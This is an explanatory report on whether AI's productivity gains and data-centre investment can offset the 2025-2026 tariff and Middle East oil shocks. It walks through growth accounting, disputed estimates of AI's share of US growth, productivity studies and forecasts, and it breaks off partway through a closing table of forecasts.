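# Can AI's Productivity Gains Offset Economic Shocks When a Few Financially Fragile Firms Supply the Technology?

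## What does it mean to offset an economic shock?

An economic shock is a sudden event that pushes an economy off its path. An oil shortage, a jump in interest rates or a fall in share prices, for example, can leave people producing and earning less than they otherwise would have. Something offsets the shock if it restores the lost output and income. Many politicians and investors hope that artificial intelligence (AI) will do so, because software that writes code, answers customers or analyses data may let people produce more per hour. Any offset from AI would also depend on the small group of firms that supplies the most capable systems, and these firms spend far more on building them than they yet earn from AI.

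In September 2026, war in the Middle East had driven up energy prices, and the Federal Reserve (the Fed, the US central bank) had just raised interest rates. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded that productivity gains from AI would help curb inflation and that Fed officials should keep an open mind about rates, according to The Business Index's *Scott Bessent Is Betting AI Can Beat Inflation* (2026). In a June interview, Bessent had already likened AI's productivity gains to those of the 1990s, when the Fed under Alan Greenspan let the economy grow fast without much inflation (Richmond, 2026, *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent Says U.S. Can Achieve 3% GDP Growth*).

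A few days before Bessent's September remarks, economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had also credited AI with softening the energy shock, but they meant strong spending on data centres and semiconductors, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OECD*. Bessent was talking about what AI helps people make, while the OECD's economists were talking about what firms buy to make AI, so either claim could be true without the other.

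### Productivity and shocks

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. If a bakery's staff work a total of 40 hours and bake 400 loaves, their labour productivity is ten loaves an hour. If the owner buys a second oven and the same staff bake 500 loaves in the same hours, labour productivity rises to 12.5 because of the extra equipment. If the owner instead rearranges the shifts so that the original oven never stands empty, output rises with the same staff and the same oven. Economists call this a rise in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that cannot be attributed to the amounts of labour and capital used. TFP is the usual measure of technical progress.

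For a whole economy, statisticians find TFP growth by subtraction:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × capital growth) − (labour's share of income × growth in hours worked)

As an illustration with invented numbers, if output and capital each grow by 3 percent in a year, hours worked grow by 1.5 percent, and capital earns a third of national income, labour productivity grows by about 1.5 percent. TFP grows by 1 percent (3 minus 1 for capital and 1 for hours), and the other half a point comes from giving each worker more capital. This matters for AI because a country that installs a great deal of new equipment can show higher labour productivity for a while with little technical progress. In a May 2026 speech, *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* (Musalem, 2026), Alberto Musalem, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis,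 attributes the recovery in US productivity since the pandemic to automation and added capital, and therefore doubts that it will persist.

A supply shock lowers what an economy can produce or raises its costs. If a bakery's mill runs short of flour, or diesel for its delivery van doubles in price, the bakery sells fewer loaves and charges more for them. A demand shock lowers what people, firms and governments want to spend. If a nearby factory closes and its workers stop buying cakes, the bakery can make as much as before but sells less. Prices tend to rise after a supply shock and fall after a demand shock, which gives a rough way to tell the two apart.

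Scarce oil is mainly a supply shock, while falling share prices and rising interest rates mostly reduce demand. Real events mix the two. A driver who pays more for petrol has less left for everything else, and a central bank that raises rates to contain inflation caused by oil adds a demand shock to the supply shock. Shocks can also be positive. Nukta reported that in July 2026 economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) described a negative supply shock from the war and a positive technology shock from AI working in opposite directions.

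### Three ways AI can hold up an economy

Spending on data centres adds demand now. When a cloud company orders a data centre, electricians, turbine makers and chip factories earn money this year, whether or not anyone finds a profitable use for the finished building. In February 2026, Fed Governor Lisa Cook described soaring investment of this sort by firms anticipating productivity gains (Cook 2026, *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel*).

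Growth depends on the change in spending, so an investment boom has to keep getting bigger to keep adding to growth. For example, if AI investment rises from $400 billion to $500 billion (illustrative figures), it adds $100 billion to demand. If investment stays at $500 billion the following year, it adds nothing further. If it falls back to $400 billion, it subtracts $100 billion, even though spending is still large.

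Rising share prices make shareholders richer, and they may spend more even if they sell nothing. A couple whose retirement account has grown, for example, may decide they can afford a new car. Economists call this the wealth effect, and Musalem counted it among the forces lifting US consumer spending in May 2026. But a gain on paper can disappear in a week, and the extra spending can disappear with it.

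Better technology raises what people can produce, and only this is a productivity gain. An accountant who learns to close the books in two days instead of four can do it again next month, and other firms can copy the method. Cook drew here on the economist Paul Romer, who stressed that people can share an idea over and over without using it up. Fed Chairman Kevin Warsh went further in November 2026, arguing that growth could stay well above its long-run average if AI broadens the supply of new ideas, according to Associated Press' *U.S. Fed chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* (2026).

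If data-centre spending and share-price gains reverse, they are likely to do so together, because both rest on a belief about future productivity. Musalem compares the promise of AI to a news shock, in which people hear that supply will be higher later and spend more today. If investors stop believing the news, firms cancel orders and share prices drop at about the same time. Warsh has sketched that sequence, as Rugaber (2026) reported in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*. In his account, firms invest heavily and shares climb, then investors come to expect less profit, shares drop, the economy slows and more people lose their jobs.

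### Why extra capacity does not repair a shortfall in demand

Suppose an economy can produce 100 units of output but people want to buy only 97, because share prices have crashed and households are saving what they can. AI then raises what the economy can produce to 101. Firms still sell only 97, so the productivity gain does little to offset the fall in demand. Unused capacity grows from 3 units to 4, and since each worker now makes more, firms need fewer workers to fill the same orders.

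Higher productivity can increase spending indirectly. Lower costs may reduce prices, so that wages buy more. Lower inflation gives a central bank room to cut interest rates, and people who expect to earn more later may spend more now. These effects take time and require confidence, which is scarce after a crash. They also may not help people whose jobs AI has replaced. Cook warned that if AI itself causes unemployment, the Fed's usual method of stimulating demand may not reduce it without adding to inflation.

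When oil is scarce, the mismatch is reversed. The economy is short of supply, and data-centre construction adds demand because builders bid for electricity and materials that other firms also need. Output holds up better than it would without the construction, but there is more upward pressure on prices. Fed Vice Chair Philip Jefferson said in February 2026 that AI-related demand could raise inflation temporarily unless monetary policy offset it, WKZO reported.

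Bessent's argument still holds against that objection, because productivity gains lower costs and so are the right kind of remedy for an oil shock. But Musalem points out that if faster productivity growth looks set to last, households borrow and firms invest against the higher incomes they expect, and the extra demand can outweigh the relief on costs. The central bank may then need higher interest rates, even though the technology works. The 1990s are also a weaker precedent than Bessent suggests. Greenspan's committee held off raising rates as productivity improved, but by Musalem's account it kept its policy rate above 5 percent, or more than 3 percent after inflation. It also had help from expanding trade and falling commodity prices, and neither is present in 2026.

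### Four tests of an offset

Even the right kind of remedy may not make up for the loss. That depends on how large the gain is, when it arrives, who receives it, and whether its source survives the shock.

Size means setting the gain against the loss, in the same units. Take a shock that leaves output 1.5 percent below the path it would have followed, and suppose that AI adds a steady amount to growth each year. (The numbers are illustrative.) Then:

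years to close the gap = size of the gap ÷ AI's yearly addition to growth

If a shock cuts output by 1.5 points, the economy needs five years to return to its old path when AI adds 0.3 percentage points a year, and a year and a half when AI adds 1 point a year. Smaller shocks take less time to offset. Schneider (2026), in *Oil shock nicked US GDP but resilience was the message*, reported that Dallas Fed researchers estimated that oil at more than $120 a barrel in spring 2026 cut US output by about 0.3 points. An AI contribution of 0.3 points a year would offset that loss in a year.

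The calculation overstates AI's ability to offset a shock, for two reasons. First, it ignores the output lost before the economy returns to its old path. In the five-year case, output averages 0.75 percent below that path, so the total loss is 3.75 percent of one year's output, and the economy would have to run above the old path for years to make it up. Second, AI's yearly contribution counts only if it was not already in the old path. If forecasters had included 0.3 points of AI growth before the shock, those 0.3 points cannot close the gap.

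Large productivity gains at particular firms also tend to produce smaller gains nationally. Musalem gives one reason, citing the economist William Baumol. When one industry becomes more productive and its output gets cheaper, labour and money often move to complementary industries that improve more slowly, so average productivity rises by less than the best cases suggest.

Productivity gains do worst on timing. Firms have to buy software, train staff and redesign their processes before a new technology makes them more productive, so measured productivity can dip before it climbs, a pattern economists call the J-curve. With a two-year delay, the five years in the illustration become seven. Households and firms with loans to repay cannot wait that long. Data-centre spending helps much sooner, since it pays wages from the day construction begins, but it does little to replace missing oil.

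Who receives the gain matters because a national or global average can recover while the people hurt by the shock do not. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) reports that the war was weighing on energy importers and vulnerable economies, while demand for AI was lifting countries that make the technology or its parts. These are often different countries. Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's head, has said that low-income countries that import their fuel are already in difficulty and also face a greater risk of falling behind on AI, according to Free Press Journal's *Global Economy Caught Between Oil Shock And AI Investment Boom*. The United States is better placed on both counts. It hosts much of the AI industry, and oil price spikes hurt it less than they once did because it has become a net exporter of petroleum, as the economists Diego Känzig, James Stock and Luca Zanotti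 explain in Brookings' *Why oil price spikes no longer guarantee a recession*.

The same split exists within each country. A rise in AI shares does not help a family that owns none and needs a mortgage when rates are above 7 percent, as Brown (2026) reported in October 2026 in *Trump's economic tightrope messaging of strong economy, high prices*. Jared Bernstein, a senior White House economist under President Biden, told Brown that pointing struggling households to good GDP or jobs figures had "talked past people".

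Survival means that the source of the gain can withstand the shock it is supposed to offset. AI investment depends on electricity and borrowing, and an energy shock that pushes up interest rates makes both more expensive. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* of April 2026 listed technology investment and easy financial conditions among the forces that had offset higher trade barriers over the previous year. It also listed financial conditions among the channels through which the Middle East conflict could do damage. By September the OECD's economists counted surging government bond yields and disappointing returns on AI among the main risks to growth. They estimated that these, together with further energy trouble and extreme weather, could take 0.7 percentage points off global growth in 2027. However, Cook observed in February 2026 that AI investment was soaring even though interest rates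 were high by the standards of the past 20 years.

Whether AI's productivity gains continue depends on a chain of suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the processors that train and run AI models, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. The chips go into data centres. Many of these belong to the hyperscalers, the very large cloud-computing companies (chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta), while specialised operators such as CoreWeave build others and rent them out. AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic train the most capable models, largely on rented computers; Alphabet, through Google, both trains models and owns data centres. People and businesses pay the labs to use the models, the labs pay the cloud companies and data-centre operators for computing, and those companies pay the chipmakers. When customers' payments don't cover the costs, investors and lenders make up the difference,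 and some of those investors are the labs' own suppliers. In what analysts call circular financing, a chipmaker or cloud company may buy a stake in a lab, lend to it or guarantee its debts, and the lab then spends the money on that same company's chips or computing.

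## What held the economy up during the shocks of 2025 and 2026?

In less than two years, the world economy went through a steep rise in US tariffs and then a war that closed the main sea route for Gulf oil, yet it kept growing at about 3 percent a year. Orders along the AI supply chain were one reason. Estimates of their share of US growth range from a fifth to more than nine-tenths, and much of the difference comes from how economists treat imported chips.

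### Tariffs, then a closed strait

A tariff is a tax on imports, so it raises costs much as more expensive oil does. IMF economists estimated that the average US tariff was 25 percent in April 2025 and 18.5 percent in January 2026, according to To Vima's *IMF sees 2026 global growth steady amid AI investment boom* (2026). In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind many of the tariffs did not authorise them. The government replaced them with a 10-point tariff on most goods, and the OECD (2026) put the average rate at 9.6 percent in April, down from 14 percent in late 2025. The two organisations evidently calculate the rate differently, but both found that it fell.

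Few forecasters expected AI to make up for the tariffs. Axios' *The global economy is still on a path to slower growth* (2025) reported that IMF economists doubted in October 2025 that it could do so in the near term. In December the OECD (2025) projected that US growth would slow from 2.0 percent in 2025 to 1.7 percent in 2026 as the tariffs took full effect, although its economists also said that AI investment was offsetting part of the shock, according to Reuters' *Tariffs, AI boom could test global growth's resilience, OECD says* (2025). A year later, after a war had disrupted energy supplies for nine months, the OECD put US growth in 2026 at 2.5 percent, as CFi.CN's *AI投资强劲支撑 OECD上调2026全球增长预测* (2026) reported.

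The war began on 28 February 2026. After US and Israeli attacks, Iran shut the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for about one-fifth of global oil and gas supplies, according to Investment Executive's *IMF expects world economy to grow a sluggish 3% this year* (2026). The OECD reported that by April, Gulf oil production had fallen 45 percent and world oil supply 13.5 percent. Crude peaked that month at nearly $120 a barrel, and US consumer price inflation rose from 2.4 percent to 4.2 percent, according to RSM (2026), an accounting and consulting firm.

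A ceasefire from April did not restore normal traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, and a US–Iran agreement collapsed in June (Martin, *The global economy is approaching a tipping point*, Wood Mackenzie, 2026). Brent crude, the international benchmark, stood at $108 in September (The Maritime Executive, *Two Tankers Attacked on Omani Route in Strait of Hormuz*). In November prices fell sharply as Middle Eastern supply surged, even though Iran stepped up its attacks on tankers (Bloomberg, *Iran Intensifies Hormuz Tanker Attacks Just as Oil Prices Slide*, 2026). October and November had more reported attacks than any other month of the war (ABC News, *Strait of Hormuz attacks have increased to highest level*, 2026). By then the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, had confirmed 130 incidents and the deaths of at least 25 seafarers (The Jerusalem Post, *Iran keeps firing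 on tankers for transiting Hormuz despite hopes of peace*). On 1 December reports of new attacks raised oil prices by nearly 5 percent and Brent to almost $95 (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December*, 2026).

Forecasts of world growth in 2026 changed far less than the price of oil. In April, *War Darkens Global Economic Outlook and Reshapes Policy Priorities*, by the IMF's chief economist (Gourinchas, 2026), put growth at 3.1 percent, down from a forecast of 3.4 percent before the war. The IMF's forecast was again 3.1 percent in October, with oil averaging $96 a barrel over the year, nearly 41 percent more than in 2025 (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). The OECD raised its forecast to 3.2 percent in December (Xinhua, 2026, *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026*).

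| Published | Forecaster | World growth in 2026 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | OECD | 2.9% | Reuters |
| January 2026 | IMF | 3.3% | To Vima |
| April 2026 | IMF | 3.1% | Gourinchas |
| June 2026 | OECD | 2.8% | OECD |
| July 2026 | IMF | 3.0% | IMF |
| September 2026 | OECD | 2.9% | Xinhua |
| October 2026 | IMF | 3.1% | Kurtenbach |
| December 2026 | OECD | 3.2% | Xinhua |

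Inflation did worse. The IMF's forecast for world inflation in 2026 rose from 4.4 percent in April to 4.7 percent in October.

### Counting imported chips

Gross domestic product (GDP) measures what a country produces, but statisticians can get at it by adding up what people buy:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

The GDP calculation subtracts imports because its other items include them. Suppose a hypothetical cloud company spends $100 million on a data centre in Ohio, of which $60 million goes on servers assembled in Mexico around Taiwanese chips and $40 million on American builders, wiring and cooling equipment. Investment rises by $100 million and imports rise by $60 million, so US GDP rises by $40 million. The servers have no net effect on US GDP because their $60 million is added as investment and subtracted as imports. The $100 million therefore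 measures American spending, of which only $40 million is American output.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) of the Bank of Italy estimate how much technology investment, net of imports, added to US growth in the first nine months of 2025. Investment in computers and related equipment grew at annualised rates of 104, 62 and 46 percent in successive quarters. Imports of the same goods also surged, because factories abroad make Nvidia's chips and assemble many of the servers. Subtracting technology imports reduced the contribution of technology investment to first-quarter growth from more than 1 percentage point to about 0.3. The net contributions in the second and third quarters were 0.6 and 0.2 points. The economists attribute around 20 percent of growth over the nine months to net technology investment, although a simple average of their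 rounded quarterly figures gives closer to 15 percent.

| Estimate | Period | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Furman, Harvard economist | First half of 2025 | Spending on information-processing equipment and software | 92% of the rise in demand |
| J.P. Morgan | 2025 | AI-related investment | 1.1 points of growth |
| Evercore ISI, research firm | First half of 2025 | Technology investment before subtracting imports | 70% of growth |
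| Carpinelli and colleagues | First nine months of 2025 | Technology investment minus technology imports | About 20% of growth |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First half of 2025 | Value added by technology industries | About 40% of growth |
| Martin | First half of 2026 | AI investment, method not given | 61% of growth |

Evercore's work is the best evidence that imports account for most of the spread, because its estimate fell from 70 percent to something close to the Bank of Italy result when its analysts subtracted imports. The 40 percent figure comes from adding up what each industry produces instead of what buyers spend. That method captures work such as running cloud services, which an investment figure leaves out, but it also includes technology unrelated to AI. Martin's 61 percent for 2026 is closer to the estimates that don't subtract imports.

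A share of growth also depends on how weak the rest of the economy is, because the same contribution is a larger share when total growth is slower. US GDP shrank at an annual rate of 0.6 percent in the first quarter of 2025. Technology investment net of imports added 0.3 percentage points and everything else subtracted 0.9, so a percentage share of growth is meaningless for that quarter. RSM put US growth at only 1.5 percent in the first half of 2026. A 61 percent share of that is about 0.9 points, which is a large contribution but smaller than the percentage suggests.

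Consumer spending added more to growth than data centres did in 2025. By the Bank of Italy's count, it contributed 0.4, 1.7 and 2.4 points in the three quarters, against 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 for technology investment net of imports. AI may have supported some of that spending by raising share prices. RSM estimates that each $1 trillion of share-price gains produces about $8 billion of direct consumer spending, and that the US market's rise of some $7 trillion between late 2025 and mid-2026 added roughly 0.3 percent to GDP. More than half of the extra spending came from the top fifth of earners. RSM's estimate covers the whole market, so only part of the effect is due to AI, and shares in AI companies later sold off in November 2026.

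None of these figures measures how much slower growth would have been without the boom. Without data centres, some of the electricians, cement and credit would have gone to other projects, which would make even the net figures too high. Investment in housing and other buildings did fall in 2025. But Carpinelli and colleagues point out that statisticians may be recording some AI servers as short-lived inputs instead of investment, and may be missing profits that American chip designers earn on hardware made abroad. Both errors would make the figures too low.

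### Taiwan and South Korea

In October 2026, IMF economists said that strong AI investment was offsetting the energy shock (Lawder, 2026, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*). The imports subtracted from American GDP are other countries' exports, so they cancel out in global GDP and AI investment counts in full. This helps explain why the IMF could give AI so much credit for global growth when AI's net contribution in the United States was modest.

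Taiwan, South Korea and Malaysia together exported over 40 percent more in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and Taiwan's first-quarter GDP was 14.5 percent higher than a year before, by Martin's figures. In June, the OECD forecast that South Korea's growth would rise from 1.0 percent in 2025 to 2.6 percent in 2026 because of demand for semiconductors. By December the figure was 3.8 percent, CFi.CN reported, compared with 1 percent for the euro area.

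These gains went to few countries. Kurtenbach reported the IMF's October calculation that 32 countries accounted for 95 percent of global growth, compared with 54 in April. Some of the countries that gained are also vulnerable to the energy shock. The OECD's economists traced energy through supply chains and found that South Korea, Japan and Taiwan were among the economies most exposed to Gulf oil and gas. South Korea and Taiwan export the chips that cushioned the world economy, and they make them with fuel that has to come through or around the Strait of Hormuz.

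### What else absorbed the shock

AI investment could not replace the lost oil supply. The replacement came largely from storage. The OECD reported that global stocks fell by 129 million barrels in March 2026 and 117 million in April, which works out at about 4 million barrels a day. Other producers exported more, Gulf exporters found new routes and Asian petrochemical plants cut back. In its December outlook the OECD also credited government support and firms' ability to adapt, according to Xinhua, but its economists warned that part of the resilience had come from using up "buffers that are now wearing thin". Households had drawn on savings, energy stocks were low and public finances were more stretched.

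The tariff shock shrank because US tariffs were lower than first announced. Gourinchas listed this among the reasons for the momentum of late 2025, along with firms' adaptation and some fiscal support.

The IMF's forecasts offer a further reason not to credit AI with the whole recovery. The pre-war forecast of 3.4 percent world growth already included the technology boom, so only AI investment beyond what the IMF expected counts as an offset. In April the IMF assumed that energy prices would rise 19 percent in 2026. It also published an adverse scenario, with a sharper increase in energy prices, in which growth was 2.5 percent. Oil then rose by about 41 percent, but the October forecast was 3.1 percent. AI investment that exceeded expectations probably explains part of the 0.6-point difference. But the adverse scenario also included tighter financial conditions, and share prices recovered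 instead, so 0.6 points is an upper limit on the combined effect of AI and everything else that went better than feared.

### A cushion that runs on electricity

In the OECD's June outlook, economists said AI investment and trade were supporting growth, but they also treated that support as a weak point. Axios' *New forecasts lay out 2 rocky paths for global economy* (2026) concluded that the boom "could leave the economy more fragile down the line", because it ties more of the world to energy markets and chip supply chains.

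The OECD described three ways an energy shock can affect AI. It raises the cost of running data centres, since energy makes up 60 percent of their operating costs. It hurts chip factories, which use a lot of electricity and materials from the Gulf such as helium. Qatar supplies just over 35 percent of the world's helium exports. It also makes shipping slower and more expensive. In March 2026 the war affected the industry directly when drones struck web-services facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, disrupting cloud services in the region.

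Higher electricity prices are probably the smallest of these problems. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack of 72 advanced AI chips costs about $4.5 million to install and around $0.2 million a year to operate, and rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year. If energy is 60 percent of the operating cost, doubling its price adds about $0.12 million a year, less than 2 percent of even the lowest rent. Shortages and tighter credit are the bigger danger, because a data centre can pay more for power but cannot run without power, chips or loans. Shortages and credit conditions both get worse the longer a disruption lasts.

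Growth is also vulnerable to a change in investors' expectations. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook, April 2026* (2026) lists a reassessment of AI's expected productivity gains among the main risks to growth, along with a longer war. The OECD added that a boom financed increasingly by debt would be more sensitive to such a reassessment.

### When the shortage outlasts the boom

Several forecasters have tried to find the point at which AI investment can no longer offset the shocks. In the OECD's milder June scenario, Gulf energy production recovers from the third quarter of 2026, and the world economy grows 2.8 percent that year and 3.1 percent the next. In the harsher one, the disruption lasts until late 2027. Oil, gas and fertiliser cost 50 percent more than in the milder case, share prices drop by 15 percent and households save more. Growth falls to 2.1 percent in 2026 and 1.8 percent in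 2027, business investment ends up nearly 5 percent lower, and some countries go into recession. The OECD said shortages that hit AI in particular could make the outcome even worse.

In an outlook written while a US–Iran deal still held, the Dutch bank Triodos compared three scenarios: oil prices peaking in the second quarter of 2026, oil prices peaking in the third, and a permanent disruption. In the first two scenarios, AI spending kept the advanced economies out of recession. In the third, every major advanced economy except the United States fell into recession, because AI investment needs steady energy, affordable finance and confident firms, and a long shortage undermines all of them. In Martin's account of an extended disruption, with empty reserves and rationing, the developed economies also contract.

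These model results depend on assumptions about how investors and central banks would react. Events so far have fallen between the OECD's two scenarios. The strait was still dangerous nine months into the war, but oil was leaving by other routes, and Brent, at nearly $95 in early December 2026, was well below the harsher price path. Growth has been higher than in either scenario. For 2027, the OECD has modelled a scenario, separate from its central forecast, in which energy prices stay high and AI shares fall. This would cut world growth by 0.7 percentage points that year and 0.6 in 2028, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OECD lifts 2026 global growth to 3.2%* (2026).

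### Spending or productivity?

Almost all of the support that economists have measured AI giving the economy came from spending. Carpinelli and colleagues write that AI shows up in the national accounts "first not as a productivity boost but as spending". The net investment figures for 2025 measure spending on buildings and equipment, RSM's share-price effect is spending by wealthy households, and Asia's export boom is the same investment counted as sales by the exporting countries.

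Only some sales of AI services add to GDP directly. When a new data centre rents out its computers, the rent is output, and at 2025 prices a fully used facility could earn back its cost in about a year. A consumer's chatbot subscription counts towards GDP. So does the computing that an AI lab rents to train a model, even with money raised from investors, because statisticians treat research as investment. When an ordinary company buys AI services, the purchase is a cost of making something else. It raises GDP only if the company then produces more, or produces the same with less, which is where a productivity gain would appear.

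There is little sign yet of productivity gains from AI in the figures that cover the shocks. Growth in output per worker in the median OECD country recovered from 0.3 percent in early 2024 to 1.2 percent at the end of 2025, but that was only about its average for 2010–19. In December 2026 the OECD estimated that AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth if people used it more widely and intensively, according to Xinhua. Fewer than 10 percent of individuals used AI every day, and most firms that had adopted it had not reorganised their work around it.

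AI's productivity gains would help economies recover from a long energy crisis, but slowly. In the OECD's harsher June scenario, the amount many economies can produce would be 1 to 1.5 percent lower at the start of 2028 than in the milder scenario. AI gains of 0.6 percentage points a year would make up a 1 percent loss in under two years, but gains of 0.2 points a year would take more than seven years to make up a 1.5 percent loss.

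## How large are AI's productivity gains?

The OECD's estimate of AI's productivity gains, 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points a year, is one of many. In some experiments, people using AI finish a task in little more than half the usual time. Economists who scale such results up to a whole country get estimates ranging from almost no gain to growth several times the normal rate. Official statistics are not yet enough to tell who is right. Most of the disagreement is about how much of the economy's work people will hand to AI.

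### Workers and firms that use AI

Researchers usually test AI at work by giving it to some people and not others. For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), more than 500 professionals did consulting, data-analysis and management tasks that took 20 to 60 minutes each. Some worked without AI, and the others each used one of 13 language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Work that met a quality threshold earned a fixed fee, so faster workers earned more per minute. Those with AI earned 81 percent more per minute before bonuses. Their work on self-contained tasks was also better, scoring 4.3 out of 7, compared with 3.5 for those without AI.

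People using newer models took about 8 percent less time for each year later their model was released, but their work was no better. The strongest models scored above 6 out of 7 on their own, but people using them handed in work that scored about 4.3, much the same as people using the weakest models. Their edits apparently made the models' answers worse. If people still make the final edits, an employer who buys a better model may get faster work but not better work.

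*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a similar result in customer service at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce group. Agents with an AI assistant worked faster and earned higher ratings from customers. But customers contacted the company again just as often, which suggests that the agents were not solving more problems. The assistant narrowed the ratings gap between weaker and stronger agents, and it disrupted the routines of some top performers.

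Gains are harder to find in the records of whole firms. *The Innovation Tax* (Kikuchi, 2026) follows 809 US financial institutions from 2018 to 2025 and compares banks that adopted generative AI with a blend of other banks that had similar earlier results. Return on equity, which is profit divided by shareholders' capital, fell by 4.28 percentage points at the adopters. The drop was 5.17 points at smaller banks and 1.29 at larger ones, probably because a large bank can spread the cost of new systems over more business. The paper counts a bank as an adopter if its regulatory filings mention generative AI, which is a crude measure of use. The Fed also raised interest rates steeply in 2022 and 2023, which hurt some banks far more than others. The result is better evidence that adoption costs money early on than that AI makes banks less productive.

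Economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard used Denmark's detailed records of earnings and working hours to study workers who had adopted chatbots. They found only small effects on both, according to *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026). The workers could still have become more productive, since a person who finishes early may spend the time on other tasks or a longer break, and neither would show up in pay.

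### From one task to a whole economy

Suppose bookkeeping makes up 5 percent of a bakery's costs and new software makes it 20 percent cheaper. The bakery can now bake the same bread for 1 percent less (5 percent of 20 percent). Economists apply the same reasoning to a country, using a result called Hulten's theorem:

gain in TFP ≈ share of the economy's tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

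Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used this rule in 2024. He started from an estimate that AI could help with 19.9 percent of tasks, weighted by their economic importance, and assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI on only 23 percent of those within ten years. That left about 4.6 percent of all tasks. For the saving, he relied on early experiments with call-centre workers and writers, which implied about 27 percent of labour costs, or 14.4 percent of total costs. So:

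0.199 × 0.23 ≈ 0.046

0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

In 2024, Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by about 0.7 percent over a decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. In June 2026 he expected a gain of about 0.55 percent over ten years, with about 5 percent of tasks profitably automated, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Fortune*. He thinks later savings will be smaller because AI will take over easily learned tasks first.

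### The same sum with 2026 figures

In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming use a national survey to estimate each quarter how much time generative AI saves US workers. They ask people who used it how many extra hours their work would have taken without it. In the first quarter of 2026, the reported savings equaled 2.16 percent of all hours worked in the economy, including the hours of people who don't use AI, up from 1.62 percent a year earlier.

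That figure already combines the share of work affected with the time saved on it. Multiplying it by labour's share of costs, which Acemoglu put at 57 percent for the tasks AI can help with, gives a TFP gain of about 1.2 percent. This is nearly twice what he expected for the decade, and it took little more than three years from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The gain over the latest year alone is about 0.3 percentage points. But these estimates rely on people's own guesses about how much time they saved, and assume that they spent all of that time producing something else.

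A second way to estimate the gains starts with the share of tasks done with AI. According to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), at least a fifth of workers use AI on more than 40 percent of their job tasks, but at least half use it on fewer than 3 percent. If a fifth of workers use AI on 40 percent of their tasks, they use it for roughly 8 percent of all work. This estimate leaves out use beyond 40 percent of tasks and counts occasional use of AI for a task as using it every time.

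The saving per task has also changed. A worker who produces 81 percent more per minute, as in the 2025 experiment, needs about 45 percent less time for each task (1 − 1/1.81). With labour at 57 percent of costs, this reduces the total cost of a task by 25.6 percent. The table combines the two savings with different shares of tasks.

| Share of tasks affected | TFP gain with a 14.4% saving | TFP gain with a 25.6% saving |
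|---|---|---|
| 4.6% (Acemoglu, 2024) | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| 8% (rough estimate of use in 2026) | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| 19.9% (every task AI could help with, on the 2024 estimate) | 2.9% | 5.1% |

Using the newer experiment's saving raises the gain by a factor of 1.8, while going from Acemoglu's 4.6 percent of tasks to the full 19.9 percent raises it by a factor of 4.3. The result therefore depends more on the share of tasks than on the saving per task. Acemoglu's share assumes that AI would be profitable for only 23 percent of the full set. He took that fraction from research on computer vision, software that interprets images, which has different costs from a chatbot. If people already use AI for about 8 percent of the economy's work, they have passed his ten-year figure of 4.6 percent, although some of that use may save very little.

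*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* omits the 23 percent because running a model costs so little compared with a professional's wages. It also assumes that models will keep getting better at saving time, which raises the average productivity boost over the decade to 175 percent. The resulting estimate is 0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57, or a gain of about 20 percent in ten years.

That result is too high even on its own assumptions. Hulten's theorem requires a cost saving, but the 175 percent figure is an increase in output per hour. A worker who produces 175 percent more per hour saves 64 percent of the time on each task, and no saving can exceed 100 percent. Replacing 1.751 with 0.64 lowers the gain to about 7 percent. Also restoring Acemoglu's 23 percent lowers it to 1.7 percent. The true figure may well lie between those two, because adoption can be expensive even when models are cheap, as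 the banks' results suggest.

The rule could also underestimate the gains. It works best for small changes and takes the list of tasks as given, so it misses new products and faster scientific research.

### Forecasts from cautious to extreme

Most private-sector economists expect generative AI to add 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, according to BMO Economics, the research arm of a Canadian bank. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) analysed 65 US industries and estimated that AI could add up to 0.9 points a year to growth in total factor productivity (TFP). They found that the Baumol effect, the drag on growth from slow-improving industries, is small if workers and capital can move freely between industries or if buyers readily switch to products that have become cheaper.

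Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, expects productivity gains of about 1.5 percentage points a year over a ten-year transition, The National reported in June 2026. That is five times the top of BMO's range.

In September 2026, Anthropic, which sells AI models and so has an interest in the answer, published *Scenarios for our Economic Future*. The paper treats each job as a bundle of tasks. AI leaves some unchanged, helps with others and takes over the rest, while new tasks appear. The results depend on how capable AI becomes and how widely people use it. Brown (2026), in *How AI might reshape the economy*, gave the figures for US GDP in January 2030: $33.56 trillion without AI, $34.10 trillion with a modest effect, $36.34 trillion with a substantial one and $44.44 trillion in the extreme case. Starting from about $31 trillion in January 2026, these figures imply yearly growth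 of roughly 2.0, 2.4, 4.1 and 9.4 percent.

| Forecast | What AI adds each year | Added to | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Under 0.1 points | TFP | AI pays on about 5% of tasks |
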